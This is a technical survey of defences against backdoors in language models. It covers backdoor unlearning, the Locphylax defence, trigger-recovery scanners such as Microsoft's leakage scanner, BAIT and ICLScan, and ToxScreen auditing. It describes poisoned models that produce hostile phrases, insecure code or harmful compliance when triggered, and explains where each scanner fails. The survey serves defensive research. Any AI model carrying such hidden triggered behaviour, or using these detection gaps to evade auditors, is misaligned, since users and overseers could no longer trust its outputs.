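Steering leaves the weights unchanged, but further training can remove the link between the trigger and the behaviour. This is fairly simple if the defender knows the trigger. The defender trains the model on text in which the normal continuation follows the trigger, and the model learns to ignore the trigger.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied whether removing a known backdoor also affects unknown ones. They used six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, with eight target behaviours in four pairs:

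- continuing in French or in German
- describing something positive or something negative
- writing one of two fixed sentences that state a name
- writing only in capitals or only in lower case

Each behaviour had its own trigger of three unusual words. Gaperon already had its language backdoors from pre-training. The researchers trained a separate copy of each model to ignore one trigger, then measured all eight success rates on 1,000 texts. A control copy trained on the same kind of text without triggers kept its backdoors, so any losses in the other copies were not due to general forgetting.

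In the 8-billion-weight Llama model, removing the German, capitals or lower-case backdoor also removed the French one. Most of these effects worked in both directions. In the larger Gaperon model, removing either language backdoor removed the other and weakened the lower-case one, even though that one was added at a later stage of training. This fits the autoencoder study, which found features that detected both the French and the German trigger in 13 of 27 suitable layers of that model.

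The fixed sentences were an exception in every model. Removing other kinds of backdoor left them almost fully active, and removing one of the two fixed sentences didn't always remove the other. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may depend on a broader or more robust mechanism than a general change in style or language. This is a reason for caution about defences tested on other behaviours, and matters for research that uses a fixed hostile phrase as its standard example.

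To explain the pattern, the researchers measured how much each attention head and MLP changed during a removal. Let s(A, c) be the average change in component c when they removed backdoor A, measured on prompts containing the trigger for B. Let s(B, c) be the change when they removed B itself. The distance between the two removals is

distance = Σ |s(A, c) − s(B, c)|, summed over all components c

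Removing A usually removed more of backdoor B when this distance was smaller. The rank correlation between the distance and B's remaining success rate was between 0.88 and 0.95 in the Qwen and Llama models, and about 0.7 in the two Gaperon models. B's success rate typically stayed high until the distance fell below some threshold, then dropped sharply.

The measure compares only the size of each change, so two removals could look alike while moving the activations in different directions. Calculating it also requires the trigger for B, so a defender can't use it to check whether removing a known backdoor has eliminated an unknown one.

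Another limitation is that all eight triggers consisted of three unusual words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore odd word sequences in general. In a small test, the researchers instead used a row of emoji as the trigger for the positive-description backdoor. Removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, while removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. But this pair had not shown strong transfer in the original experiment either, so the test provides little evidence about triggers of different forms.

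Bouger and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors in a model and later remove them, in the hope that this also removes any malicious ones. Their results suggest that this could work for some backdoors, but the harmless backdoors would need to be similar enough to the unknown malicious ones.

### Overwriting backdoors nobody has found

Locphylax, a defence presented at ACL 2026 in *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026), works in much the same way but first tries to make the backdoors more alike. It trains two known backdoors with harmless responses into a suspect model and pulls together the last-layer activations that their triggers produce. According to the paper, the unknown backdoor tends to join this cluster, and its trigger then starts to produce the defender's harmless response. A second round of training teaches the model to answer normally when a trigger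 is present.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on three models that classified the sentiment of short texts. The hidden triggers were a word, a phrase or a paragraph. The table gives the average attack success rate for the three triggers:

| Model | Before | After ordinary fine-tuning on clean data | After Fine-Mixing, an earlier defence | After Locphylax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95.6% | 41.5% | 18.7% | 5.9% |
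| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.3% | 27.5% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.3% | 89.6% | 9.4% | 4.4% |

Average accuracy on normal inputs rose slightly in all three models. According to the abstract, Locphylax outperforms earlier methods by 28.1% to 69.3%, but in these results it leads Fine-Mixing by only about 14 percentage points on average. The improvement is still considerable, especially on Llama.

An experiment with attention heads supports the explanation that the backdoors merge. Before the defender added new backdoors to the Qwen model, disabling a single head in layer 18, the most important layer for the original trigger, reduced that trigger's success by 40% on average. Afterwards, the most important layer was layer 4, and disabling one head there reduced the original trigger's success by 94%. The new backdoors also depended most on the heads in layer 4.

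Locphylax also reduced success rates to between 0% and 8.25% for backdoors planted by other methods, such as direct edits to the weights. In another test, it completely removed the behaviour of two models that began with a refusal and then gave a harmful answer. However, the test used only 26 prompts, and ordinary fine-tuning had already reduced the behaviour to 8% in one of the models.

The results seem more encouraging than those of Bouger and colleagues, who found that backdoors producing fixed sentences survived the removal of other backdoors. In one of Lin and colleagues' main examples, the hidden behaviour was also fixed text, a single word at the start of the answer. The difference may be due to the extra step of clustering the backdoors, the simpler task or the different training. Neither study tested the other's method. The Locphylax experiments also used fixed text as triggers,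 so it is unclear whether a trigger defined by meaning would join the cluster.

Several newer methods try to isolate the backdoor within the weights. *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news article from November, describes three. One searches the small set of weights that fine-tuning adds to a model for the directions through which a backdoor acts, then removes those directions. This cut the backdoor's success rate from nearly 100% to below 10%. Another plants different backdoors in copies of the suspect model, finds the components that all these backdoors change, suppresses those components and briefly retrains the model.

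The third method lets the model learn the backdoor during training but steers it into a separate block, which the developer then switches off. In most tests on four model families, the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to between 0% and 10%. The developer has to add the block before training on the suspect data, so the method protects a company that fine-tunes its own model but not someone who downloads one that already has a backdoor.

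## Finding an unknown trigger from the model's weights

Someone who downloads a model usually gets the weights, the tokenizer and some settings, but not the training data or the trigger for any backdoor. Defences such as Locphylax may remove a backdoor without finding its trigger, but then nobody learns whether the model had a backdoor. *Trigger recovery*, which some papers call trigger inversion, tries to reconstruct the trigger or another input that works equally well. Anyone can then check the result by entering it into the model.

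### The size of the search

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000^5, or about 3.4 × 10^22, strings of five tokens. Testing all of them at a million per second would take about a billion years, and many triggers are longer than five tokens.

GCG handles numbers like this by guiding its search with a score that measures how close the model is to producing a target output. But a tester looking for an unknown backdoor knows neither the trigger nor the target output. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *BAIT* that a seven-token target has 32,000^7 possibilities, or about 3.4 × 10^31.

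Researchers tried searching for the trigger and the target together. Their program changed the trigger until different prompts led to the same next token, took that token as the start of the target, and repeated the process for the token after it. But each change to the trigger could undo the target tokens already found. On a Llama 2 model that the researchers had poisoned, GCG and three similar searches ended with a loss of about 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the real trigger and target. Across many models, five searches of this kind reached an average AUROC of 0.61, not much better than guessing.

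### How Microsoft's scanner narrows it

The scanner Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026 takes its candidate triggers from text the suspect model has memorised. It runs the model many times but needs no gradients or further training.

The scanner first makes the model leak its training data. Chat software puts a marker before each user message, and fine-tuning teaches the model what usually follows this marker. If the input ends right after the marker, the model writes a user message, which often closely resembles one from its fine-tuning data. The scanner does this 510 times, with settings ranging from greedy decoding to fairly random sampling, to collect varied texts.

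Backdoored models were especially prone to leaking their poisoned training examples. The researchers collected 6,120 outputs from 12 versions of Phi-4-mini and matched each output with the most similar training example. The training examples that were most often close matches all contained the trigger. With the hostile-phrase backdoor, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the leaked outputs, depending on the model family. With the insecure-code backdoor, it appeared in 42% of them for one family and 51% for the other.

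But the experiment made leaking easy. Half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned with the same trigger, so it was probably the most common text after the marker. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, planted backdoors with 250 documents among billions of tokens. Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't test backdoors planted during pre-training, whose triggers might leak much less often.

The leaked text is too long to test piece by piece, so the scanner next looks for recurring fragments. It groups similar outputs, finds strings of four to six characters that occur in at least a third of a group, and joins those that overlap. If the trigger were "blue heron", the fragments "blue h", "ue her" and "heron" would join to form the whole phrase. The scanner keeps the fragments from the largest group and cuts them into candidates of two, five and ten tokens.

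It then adds each candidate x to a few ordinary prompts p, runs the model, and computes a combined loss:

L(x) = average over prompts p of [γ·A(x, p) + δ·E(x, p) + ζ·D(x, p)]

A low loss means that the candidate behaves like a trigger. The numbers γ, δ and ζ set how much each term counts.

A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. Later tokens normally attend to earlier ones, but in the backdoored models the trigger's tokens attended mostly to each other, and the rest of the prompt largely did not attend to them. Because tokens cannot attend to later ones, a chart of attention normally forms a triangle. With a trigger present, it splits into two smaller triangles, one for the trigger and one for the prompt. The trigger can still control the answer, probably because the positions where the model writes the answer can attend directly to the trigger.

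E is the average entropy of the next-token probabilities over the first part of the answer. A model that is about to repeat a fixed phrase is nearly certain of each token, so its entropy is close to zero. Some useless candidates also lower the entropy by making the model stop immediately or repeat a single token, so E includes penalties for both.

D measures how far the candidate moves the model from its normal answer. The scanner first records the tokens b(1), b(2), …, b(S) that the model writes in response to the prompt alone. It then adds the candidate and looks up the probability p that the model now gives to each of these tokens:

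D(x, p) = [log p(b(1)) + … + log p(b(S))] / (S · log V)

where V is the size of the vocabulary. Suppose V is 100,000. If the normal tokens each keep a probability of 0.5, D is −0.06. If they each drop to 0.0001, D is −0.80, which lowers the loss much more.

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. To detect fixed outputs, it gives the model 24 easy questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold, and measures how similar the 24 responses are on a scale from 0 to 1. Normal answers have little in common, but a model that repeats one phrase gives almost the same response every time. If a candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5, the scanner classifies the model as backdoored. To detect insecure code, it uses CodeQL, a program that looks for known security flaws,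 and classifies the model as backdoored if a candidate more than doubles the share of flawed programs.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say the method requires no knowledge of the target behaviour, which is true of the leaking and the search for fragments but less so of the later steps. They weighted entropy most for the hostile phrase and attention most for insecure code, based on what they had seen each backdoor do. The final test also depends on the behaviour. A tester who doesn't know what to expect would have to try both versions, and both might miss a third kind of behaviour.

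### What it found

The researchers tested 47 backdoored models, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion weights, and 13 clean ones. They had poisoned 45 of the backdoored models themselves and downloaded the other two. On the hostile-phrase task from *Sleeper Agents*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models, including both downloaded ones. On the insecure-code task, it detected five of six. It flagged none of the clean models.

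Zero false positives in 13 clean models is encouraging but doesn't prove that the rate is low. If the scanner wrongly flagged a share r of all clean models, it would pass 13 in a row with probability (1 − r)^13. This falls below 5% only when r is above about 21%, which is therefore the 95% upper bound. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold, because a fragment about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar. The true rate matters a lot when backdoors are rare. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 models in a public collection have backdoors. A scanner that detects 88% of backdoors would find about nine of them, but with a false positive rate of 1% it would also flag about 100 clean models.

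The 13 clean models went through only the fixed-output test, so the false positive rate of the insecure-code test is unknown. This matters for one of the five detections, where the candidate that led the scanner to flag the model was a scrap of program code that didn't resemble the real trigger. The researchers regard it as an inexact trigger, but a scrap of code might also make an untampered model write riskier programs, and only a test on clean models could rule this out. In the other four cases, the scanner recovered all or much of the real trigger.

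These results also suggest that the false trigger rate of 0.858 for one insecure-code model is a misprint. The scanner flagged this model because a candidate trigger more than doubled the model's share of flawed programs, which would be impossible if the share were already 0.858.

The evidence is also narrower than the number of models suggests, because the models had only two triggers between them. All 41 hostile-phrase models had the same trigger and the same phrase, and all six insecure-code models shared another trigger. The scanner worked well across different models, fine-tuning methods and random seeds, but the experiment doesn't show how well it would work across many different triggers.

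The method missed the trigger in five hostile-phrase models, at two different stages. In a small Gemma model and two small Qwen models, the real trigger was among the candidates, but pieces of the hostile phrase had leaked along with it and scored better on the loss, even though adding them to a prompt didn't produce the target behaviour. A person reading the list of candidates would probably have become suspicious anyway, since a helpful assistant has little reason to recite that phrase. In the other two, both Llama models, the trigger never reached the scoring step because the search for recurring fragments had picked out ordinary instructions instead. The single miss on the insecure-code task had the same cause.

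### Why an inexact trigger is often enough

The scanner works partly because it doesn't need to find the exact trigger. In two Llama models, the best candidate was the trigger's opening punctuation mark followed by the start of an ordinary question, yet it still produced the hostile phrase on every test prompt. In two of the small Gemma models, roughly the first half of the trigger was enough.

The results were similar for random selections of the trigger's five tokens. The Llama models responded often, especially to three or more tokens, and some models also responded to triggers with a similar meaning. *TokenScanner* (2026) reports the same effect in small add-ons for image generators, where most fragments of a trigger, and most tokens with similar embeddings, could set off the backdoor. A likely reason is that these models weren't trained to ignore near misses. The clean examples had no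 trigger at all, so any feature that separated them from the triggered examples was enough.

This tolerance makes the search much smaller. If one token of a five-token trigger works alone, a tester can find it by trying 32,000 single tokens instead of 3.4 × 10^22 strings. The tolerance also means that a scanner may still work if it cuts a fragment in the wrong place.

Some backdoors respond less reliably to an inexact trigger. On the insecure-code task, a candidate missing the trigger's first word made one Llama model write flawed code on 45% of prompts, while the complete trigger made another do so on 90%. A phrase that looked similar to the trigger also mostly failed to activate the backdoor in one of the Llama models that Souly and colleagues poisoned.

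When many strings trigger the behaviour, a tester may be unable to tell which one the attacker chose. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) suggests that recovering the exact string may then be impossible in principle, and describes the result of such a search as "trigger-equivalent". This makes little difference when deciding whether to use a model, but it matters more when searching old logs for signs that an attacker has used the backdoor.

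### Reconstructing the target instead

BAIT, which Shen and colleagues developed after their joint search failed, searches for the target response rather than the trigger. A model trained to answer a trigger with a fixed sentence also learns the sentence itself. Clean training text rarely begins the same way, so the model learns how to continue those first words almost entirely from the poisoned examples. Given the first token of the target, it will therefore often produce the rest, even without the trigger.

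The researchers derived a lower bound for this effect. Let α be the probability that the model gives the whole target when the trigger is present, and let m be the length of the target in tokens. Now take any prompt and add the first t − 1 tokens of the target. With a large vocabulary and the poisoning rates in the study, 1% to 10%, the average probability of target token t should be at least about

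α^((t + 1)/m)

With α = 0.8 and m = 10, this bound falls from 0.94 for the second token to 0.78 for the tenth. The derivation assumes that the trigger and target occur only in the poisoned examples and that the model learns every token of a response equally well. Real models can fall below the bound when these assumptions are false.

BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the possible first token of a target. It adds the token to the end of 20 harmless prompts and averages the model's next-token probabilities across them. It then adds the most probable token and repeats the process, for up to 20 tokens. The averages are high for a hidden target because the model continues it in the same way whatever the prompt, whereas the continuation of an ordinary opening word depends on the prompt. BAIT scores each sequence by the average of its tokens' probabilities and classifies the model as backdoored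 if the highest score is above 0.9.

Twenty prompts are too few for very reliable averages. In one poisoned model, the target began with "We have", but the average probabilities after "We" were 0.26 for "are" and only 0.17 for "have". With several hundred prompts, the average for "have" settled at 0.68. Running that many prompts for every token would be slow, so BAIT looks one token further ahead when the entropy suggests that the leading candidates are close. After "We have", the next token of the target had an average probability of 0.99, while the best continuation of "We are" had 0.17, so BAIT chose "have". If the entropy is very high, BAIT abandons the sequence to save time.

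Shen and colleagues evaluated BAIT on 153 models, about half of them poisoned. On the main set of open models, it reached an average AUROC of 0.98. It made no mistakes on 20 larger models, some with 70 billion weights. BAIT needs only the output probabilities, so it can also scan some closed models. The researchers poisoned three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service, and BAIT flagged all three and reconstructed two of the targets exactly.

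Searching for the target can work whatever form the trigger takes. Most of the poisoned models in the study had a trigger in two parts, one in the system message and one in the user's message, which would be hard to find by searching for a single string. BAIT might also detect a semantic trigger, if the model always gives the same response to it. The tester would learn what the backdoor makes the model write, but not what the trigger is.

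BAIT's main weakness is that the target output has to be more or less fixed. An insecure program differs with every request, so there is no single sequence to reconstruct. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a separate scanner for models that write code. BAIT also gets slower as vocabularies grow. It took about five minutes for Llama 2 models, which have 32,000 tokens, and 40 minutes for Gemma models of the same size, which have 256,000.

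### Testing how easily a model learns another trigger

*ICLScan* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) detects a backdoor without reconstructing its trigger. It puts a few examples into the prompt in which a new, made-up trigger leads to a bad output, then checks how often the new trigger works on further requests. Pang, Hao and colleagues found that a backdoored model picks up such a trigger much more readily than a clean one, so they classify a model as backdoored if the success rate exceeds a threshold. They report nearly perfect detection, with a modest number of queries and no access to the weights. But the examples have to show the target behaviour, so the tester must already have a good idea of what the backdoor does.

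Bullwinkel and colleagues ran both rival methods on their hostile-phrase models. They report these detection rates:

| Model family | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | Not finished after 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

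ICLScan did poorly even when the researchers gave it the exact hostile phrase, and without the phrase it detected none of the models. BAIT often selected harmless strings that scored higher than the real target, so it needed another language model to pick out suspicious text.

The comparison probably favours the Microsoft scanner, because its developers ran the rival methods themselves, on models they had used to develop their own scanner. BAIT's detection rates look like fractions of 7 and 13, although the families contain 6 and 12 backdoored models. The count may have included a clean model in each family, in which case BAIT's result for Phi-4-mini could be almost as good as the Microsoft scanner's. The timeout is surprising because Shen and colleagues had scanned a Gemma model about 25 times larger in 40 minutes, though differences in hardware or settings may explain it. The table also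 leaves out false positives, so the detection rates are hard to judge.

ICLScan's results are harder to explain away, because it was nearly perfect in its own paper but missed more than half of these models. At the least, its success seems to depend strongly on how the backdoor was planted. An independent test of all three methods, on models that none of their developers made, would be more informative than any of the published figures.

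### Recovering triggers from classifiers

Trigger recovery is much easier when a model can give only a few answers. A tester who suspects that a film-review classifier has a trigger can look for a string that makes it label negative reviews as positive, then for one that does the reverse.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, built up candidate triggers one token at a time. Their program scored about 30,000 single tokens, kept the best 20, extended each with each of the other tokens, and again kept the best 20. It needed a few million tests to reach three tokens, while trying every three-token combination would have taken 2.7 × 10^13 tests.

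The difficulty is that many ordinary words also push a classifier towards one answer. "Magnificent" makes a review look positive, but nobody planted it. Wallace and colleagues used such words as triggers on untampered models. To avoid them, the program minimises

L(z) = M(z) + λ·K(z)

where M(z) is the average lead of the correct answer over the suspected target when candidate z is present, and K(z) is the similarity between the model's activations for z and its activations for genuine examples of the target class. The number λ sets how much similarity counts. "Magnificent" has a low M but a high K. A planted trigger with a neutral meaning should have low values for both.

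The researchers fine-tuned ten copies of a small model and poisoned five of them with the same neutral three-word phrase. One word of the phrase ranked among the top five single tokens in every poisoned model, and the full phrase ranked first or second among the three-token candidates in two of them. The scores separated all five poisoned models from the five clean ones. The results are good for such a simple search, but they come from one trigger, one small model and a task with two possible answers.

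A defender can also recover triggers from a classifier that aren't fixed strings, such as a biblical writing style or a certain sentence structure, which no search over tokens would find. In *BadLLM-TG*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a large language model examine the suspicious training examples and describe what they had in common. The model then rewrote clean examples to match its description and used the classifier's responses to revise it. Finally, the researchers retrained the classifier on rewritten examples with correct labels. On average, the attack success rate fell from 93% to 14% and accuracy on normal text fell from 92% to 89%, though in one case accuracy fell from 91% to 70%.

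BadLLM-TG needs the poisoned training set, which someone who downloads a finished model doesn't have. It suits a company that has trained a classifier on data it no longer trusts. In the main experiments, a fifth of the examples were poisoned.

### What a scan can miss

Microsoft's scanner looks for a string that recurs in leaked text, so it is designed for triggers with fixed wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the leaking step on a backdoor that responds to an obsessive tone in messages about a fictional franchise. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. The test used one sampling setting and stopped each text after 30 tokens, so it wasn't a full run of the scanner. Even a perfect leak might not help much, because people can express the same tone in many ways, so no single fragment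 would recur.

Each new kind of behaviour also needs its own final test, and neither existing test would detect a backdoor that subtly slants the model's opinions. A tester who already suspects a certain behaviour can instead search for inputs that produce it, as ToxScreen does.

In its summary of the work, Microsoft warns that the scanner may miss triggers planted as fingerprints, which is a significant gap because fingerprints closely resemble backdoors. The company recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

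The scanner also assumes that the backdoor came from fine-tuning on poisoned examples. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a backdoor made by editing fewer than ten neurons, the units inside a layer. The technique involves no retraining (Pogorelec, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, 2026), so the model has no poisoned examples to leak. According to Microsoft, advanced AI agents can spot such edits by examining the weights.

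Reading attention patterns requires access to the model's files, so outsiders can't use the scanner on commercial models available only over the internet. The developers of those models could, but the largest model in the experiments had 14 billion weights. The method only has to run a model, so it has no obvious size limit, but nobody has shown that larger models leak their triggers as readily or have the same attention pattern. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reasonably concludes that the scanner is a valuable layer of protection but can't certify a large frontier model. The scanner also doesn't examine the software and stored memory around a model, where an attacker could also hide instructions.

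Someone who has both the original model and the suspect one can compare their weights. Khilar recovered a token of the trigger this way in 14 of 14 small models, without running them. However, Khilar also reviews cryptographic proofs that an attacker can build certain backdoors that no efficient test of the weights will detect. These proofs concern attackers who construct the weights directly, mostly in networks much simpler than a language model. For backdoors learned from poisoned data, Khilar cites an argument that a defender with the weights should be able to reconstruct the link between trigger and behaviour if ordinary training can find it. The successful scans fit this argument, but they cover too few triggers to settle the question.

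## Working back from a known behaviour to its trigger

An auditor can often describe and recognise a worrying behaviour without knowing what triggers it. A company that lets a model edit its software may worry about deliberate security flaws, for example, and a newspaper may worry about a hidden bias towards some politician. Qin, Hua and colleagues call the task of finding the trigger *trigger reconstruction*. Knowing the behaviour lets the auditor score candidate triggers by whether they produce it, even if the trigger is a subject or a style and there is no fixed string for the model to leak.

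In a post about ToxScreen, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that an auditor has to know the behaviour in advance. One reason is that every model has countless harmless triggers. A request to answer in Spanish reliably switches the language, so a tool that flagged every such switch would raise mostly false alarms. They also argue that a well-made backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears. That claim is too strong, since BAIT reconstructed hidden target sentences without the trigger, and the Microsoft scanner found triggers in text that the models leaked. But both methods work best when the backdoor involves fixed wording.

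### Trying candidates one at a time

Hughes and colleagues released ToxScreen in July 2026 to test what an auditor can achieve in this position. Their auditor has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data, no trusted clean version of the model, and no assurance that there is a backdoor at all. The roughly 800 models derive from six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Each backdoor has one of four target behaviours, and some took hold much better than others. The table gives the attack success rate of the strongest backdoor of each kind:

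| Target behaviour | Llama 1B | Qwen 4B | OLMo 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 38% | 22% | 64% | 82% | 79% | 40% |
| Labelling harmful requests as safe | 100% | 100% | 100% | 15% | 70% | 96% |
| Answering in a very negative tone | 83% | 85% | 5% | 71% | 75% | 8% |
| Being negative about one named person | 95% | 63% | 92% | 97% | 55% | 100% |

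No search can be expected to find a trigger that hardly works, so some of the failures below are due to a weak backdoor rather than the search method.

The simplest method they tried is a *token look-up*. They took about 24,000 random vocabulary entries, added the planted trigger to the list, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, and ranked them by attack success rate. This takes about 3.6 million responses per model. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, behaviour and trigger type, and in the top three in 17. A random ranking would put it first about once in 24,000 attempts.

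The trigger for complying with harmful requests succeeded on 97% of prompts in the Llama model with 8 billion weights and on 87% in OLMo, ranking first in both. These rates are higher than those in the table, perhaps because the answers were judged differently in the two tests.

The result shows that the ranking works, but not that an auditor would find the trigger, because the researchers had put it in the candidate list. They also inserted every candidate at the position in the prompt where the trigger had appeared in training, which an auditor wouldn't know. A random sample of 24,000 tokens from a vocabulary the size of Qwen2's (151,936 entries) would include a given single-token trigger only about 16% of the time. Testing the whole vocabulary would take about 23 million responses, which is possible but requires a lot of computation. Testing every pair of tokens would mean 23 billion candidates,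 so for longer phrases the auditor needs another way to choose candidates.

GCG can build longer strings by following the gradient, but it found general jailbreaks and never recovered a planted trigger. Hughes and colleagues also tried a version that rewards strings for moving the activations away from the refusal direction, which found stronger jailbreaks but no triggers. The search stops at any string that produces the behaviour, whether or not somebody planted it.

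### Why a high score is not proof

The look-up has a similar problem. In the Llama model with 8 billion weights, the median random token got the model to comply with 53% of harmful requests, so a success rate of 60% would do little to single out a candidate. In the Qwen classifier, the planted trigger ranked first, but this meant almost nothing because almost any random token flipped the label. The trigger ranked only 23rd in the OLMo classifier and 345th in the Qwen model that complied with harmful requests, because other tokens scored higher. The abstract states that the look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective, but the trigger must also work clearly better than all other tokens.

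Chance inflates the scores at the top of such a list. Suppose all 24,000 candidates have a true success rate of 53%, and each is tested on 150 prompts with independent results. The standard error of each measured rate is about 4 percentage points, and the highest-scoring candidate will score around 70%. An auditor can correct for this by retesting the top candidates on new prompts.

A matched clean model helps more. The clean classifiers that Hughes and colleagues trained had no outlier comparable to the planted triggers. But the auditor in their scenario has no such model. The nearest substitute would be another model of the same family, which may have been fine-tuned differently and have different weaknesses.

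Hughes and colleagues suggest that general weakness is a warning sign, since a model that almost any token can jailbreak is abnormal. This seems a reasonable ground for not using the model, but it is poor evidence of a backdoor, because careless fine-tuning could have the same effect. They also found that the backdoors shifted scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, by up to 10 percentage points, while average accuracy across four tests stayed within about 2.5 points. Backdoors that suppressed refusal lowered the TruthfulQA score, and those that made the model negative raised it. Measuring the shift requires a matched clean model for comparison, so the auditor in the scenario couldn't measure it either.

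### Curvature

A planted trigger and an ordinary jailbreak can both stop a model from refusing, but perhaps in different ways. To look for a difference, Hughes and colleagues measured a form of *curvature*, which describes how a slope changes when another quantity changes.

They start with a readout B, the dot product of the model's activations with the refusal direction. B is high when the model is about to refuse. The gradient of B with respect to the weights gives the importance of each weight for refusing this particular input. The next step is to measure how much that gradient changes when the input changes slightly:

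M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x

Here θ stands for the weights in the last few layers and x for the input embeddings. M has one row per weight and one column per input number, which makes it far too large to write out, so the researchers calculate only its largest singular value, σ. This is the biggest change in the gradient that an input shift of length 1 can cause. The score of a candidate c compares σ with and without it:

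ρ(c) = σ with c in the prompt / σ without c

If adding a candidate lowers σ from 50 to 10, then ρ is 0.2. The researchers reasoned that when the model refuses a request, it uses the weights responsible for refusal, so σ is large. A planted trigger would bypass those weights and σ would drop sharply, whereas a jailbreak would only reduce their output.

The measurements roughly fit this idea. Among candidates that produced the behaviour on at least 30% of prompts, ρ was high for most ordinary tokens and low for nearly all planted triggers. An auditor could therefore use the look-up to list candidate triggers, then use curvature to rule out many of the ordinary tokens.

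The paper gives two different cut-offs, however. In the method description and the appendix, a candidate is suspicious if ρ is at most 0.70, but the results and the accompanying chart use 0.80. A candidate with a ρ of 0.75 would be suspicious only under the second cut-off, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. If the researchers chose the looser value after seeing which triggers it would keep, the filter will do worse on new models. The chart also averages the planted triggers for each model size, which could hide individual misses.

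Hughes and colleagues report that a scan combining curvature with the refusal readout recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, against 0% for GCG. But the scan chose from a list of candidates, while GCG had to build its string from scratch. The plain look-up is a fairer comparison. It ranked the trigger first in half of its cases, although the two tests used different sets of models and candidates. Their post also reports that a simpler check, measuring only the length of the refusal direction, reveals very little because the length is nearly the same in backdoored and clean models.

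### Triggers that spread to related subjects

The ToxScreen backdoor with Joe Biden as its trigger also responded to other politicians. In the Llama model with 8 billion weights, phrases naming Donald Trump and Barack Obama activated it with success rates of up to 97%, although nobody had planted them. Their curvature ratios were between 0.14 and 0.22, so the filter would also classify them as planted triggers. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to respond to prominent American politicians in general.

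General weakness could explain part of this, since random tokens also worked quite often in a model of this size, but 97% is far above the median of 53%. It is less clear whether the category is politicians or simply famous people. Finding out would require testing the names of athletes and actors as well.

Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, found a similar spread with a different kind of backdoor. Fine-tuning a model on narrowly harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects too, which is known as *emergent misalignment*. After Saxena attached an instruction to each harmful training example, the model gave harmful answers mainly when the instruction was present. One instruction was to begin the response with a saying about a duck. With the original saying, 17.5% of answers to open-ended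 questions were misaligned. With three other duck sayings, the rates were 15.0%, 17.5% and 23.8%. Almost no answers were misaligned without any such instruction.

Saxena takes this as evidence that the model responds to the meaning of the phrase. But all four prompts told the model to open with a set phrase, and the comparison prompts did not, so the real trigger may be that instruction, whatever the phrase is about. A second experiment, with an instruction about formatting, shows that wording still matters. The model gave 21.8% misaligned answers with the original wording, and 11.2% and 10.0% with two paraphrases.

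In the main experiments, the training data contained no normal examples, yet models trained on medical advice gave only 0% to 1% misaligned answers without the trigger. Models trained on financial advice gave more, at 6% to 16%. The medical results show that normal examples aren't always necessary to keep a behaviour conditional, probably because the models had already learned to behave well before this training.

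The spread helps an auditor at first, because a guess close to the right subject may produce the behaviour. It then makes the exact trigger harder to establish. An auditor who finds that "Barack Obama" sets off a backdoor might report the wrong politician as its subject, unless they also test the names of related politicians and compare how often each one produces the behaviour.

### Reading the trigger from a steering vector

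A list of tokens is of little use if the trigger is an idea that people can express in thousands of ways. In 2025 Qin and colleagues looked for such triggers inside the model instead. They started from a known response and searched for a change in the model's activations that would produce it on ordinary prompts. If the backdoor works by recognising a subject, the easiest change might be one that makes the model process the prompt as if that subject were present. A sparse autoencoder could then identify the subject.

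The simpler of their two successful approaches takes ordinary prompts and calculates the direction g in which the activations would have to move to make the known response more likely. It then compares g with the direction d(j) of each feature in the autoencoder:

score(j) = g · d(j)

The features with the highest scores are the candidates. The stronger approach learns a steering vector directly, as a combination of features with strengths v(1), v(2) and so on. It minimises

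−log p(known response | prompt, steering by v) + λ·(|v(1)| + |v(2)| + …)

The first term rewards a vector that produces the response. The second penalises every feature used, so most strengths end up at zero and a person has only a few features to read.

Qin and colleagues trained three versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights to give a fixed reply when a certain subject came up:

| Trigger | Reply on triggered prompts | Reply on other prompts |
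|---|---|---|
| Anything to do with fruit | 91% | 1% |
| Fruit and snow sports together | 96% | 1% |
| Astrology in prophetic language | 91% | 0% |

In the fruit model, the simpler approach's two highest-scoring features concerned fruit and harvests. With two subjects, snow and fruit, this approach took two rounds. It found features for snow first, then features for fruit after the researchers had added snow to the prompts. The learned steering vector had both subjects among its three strongest features straight away.

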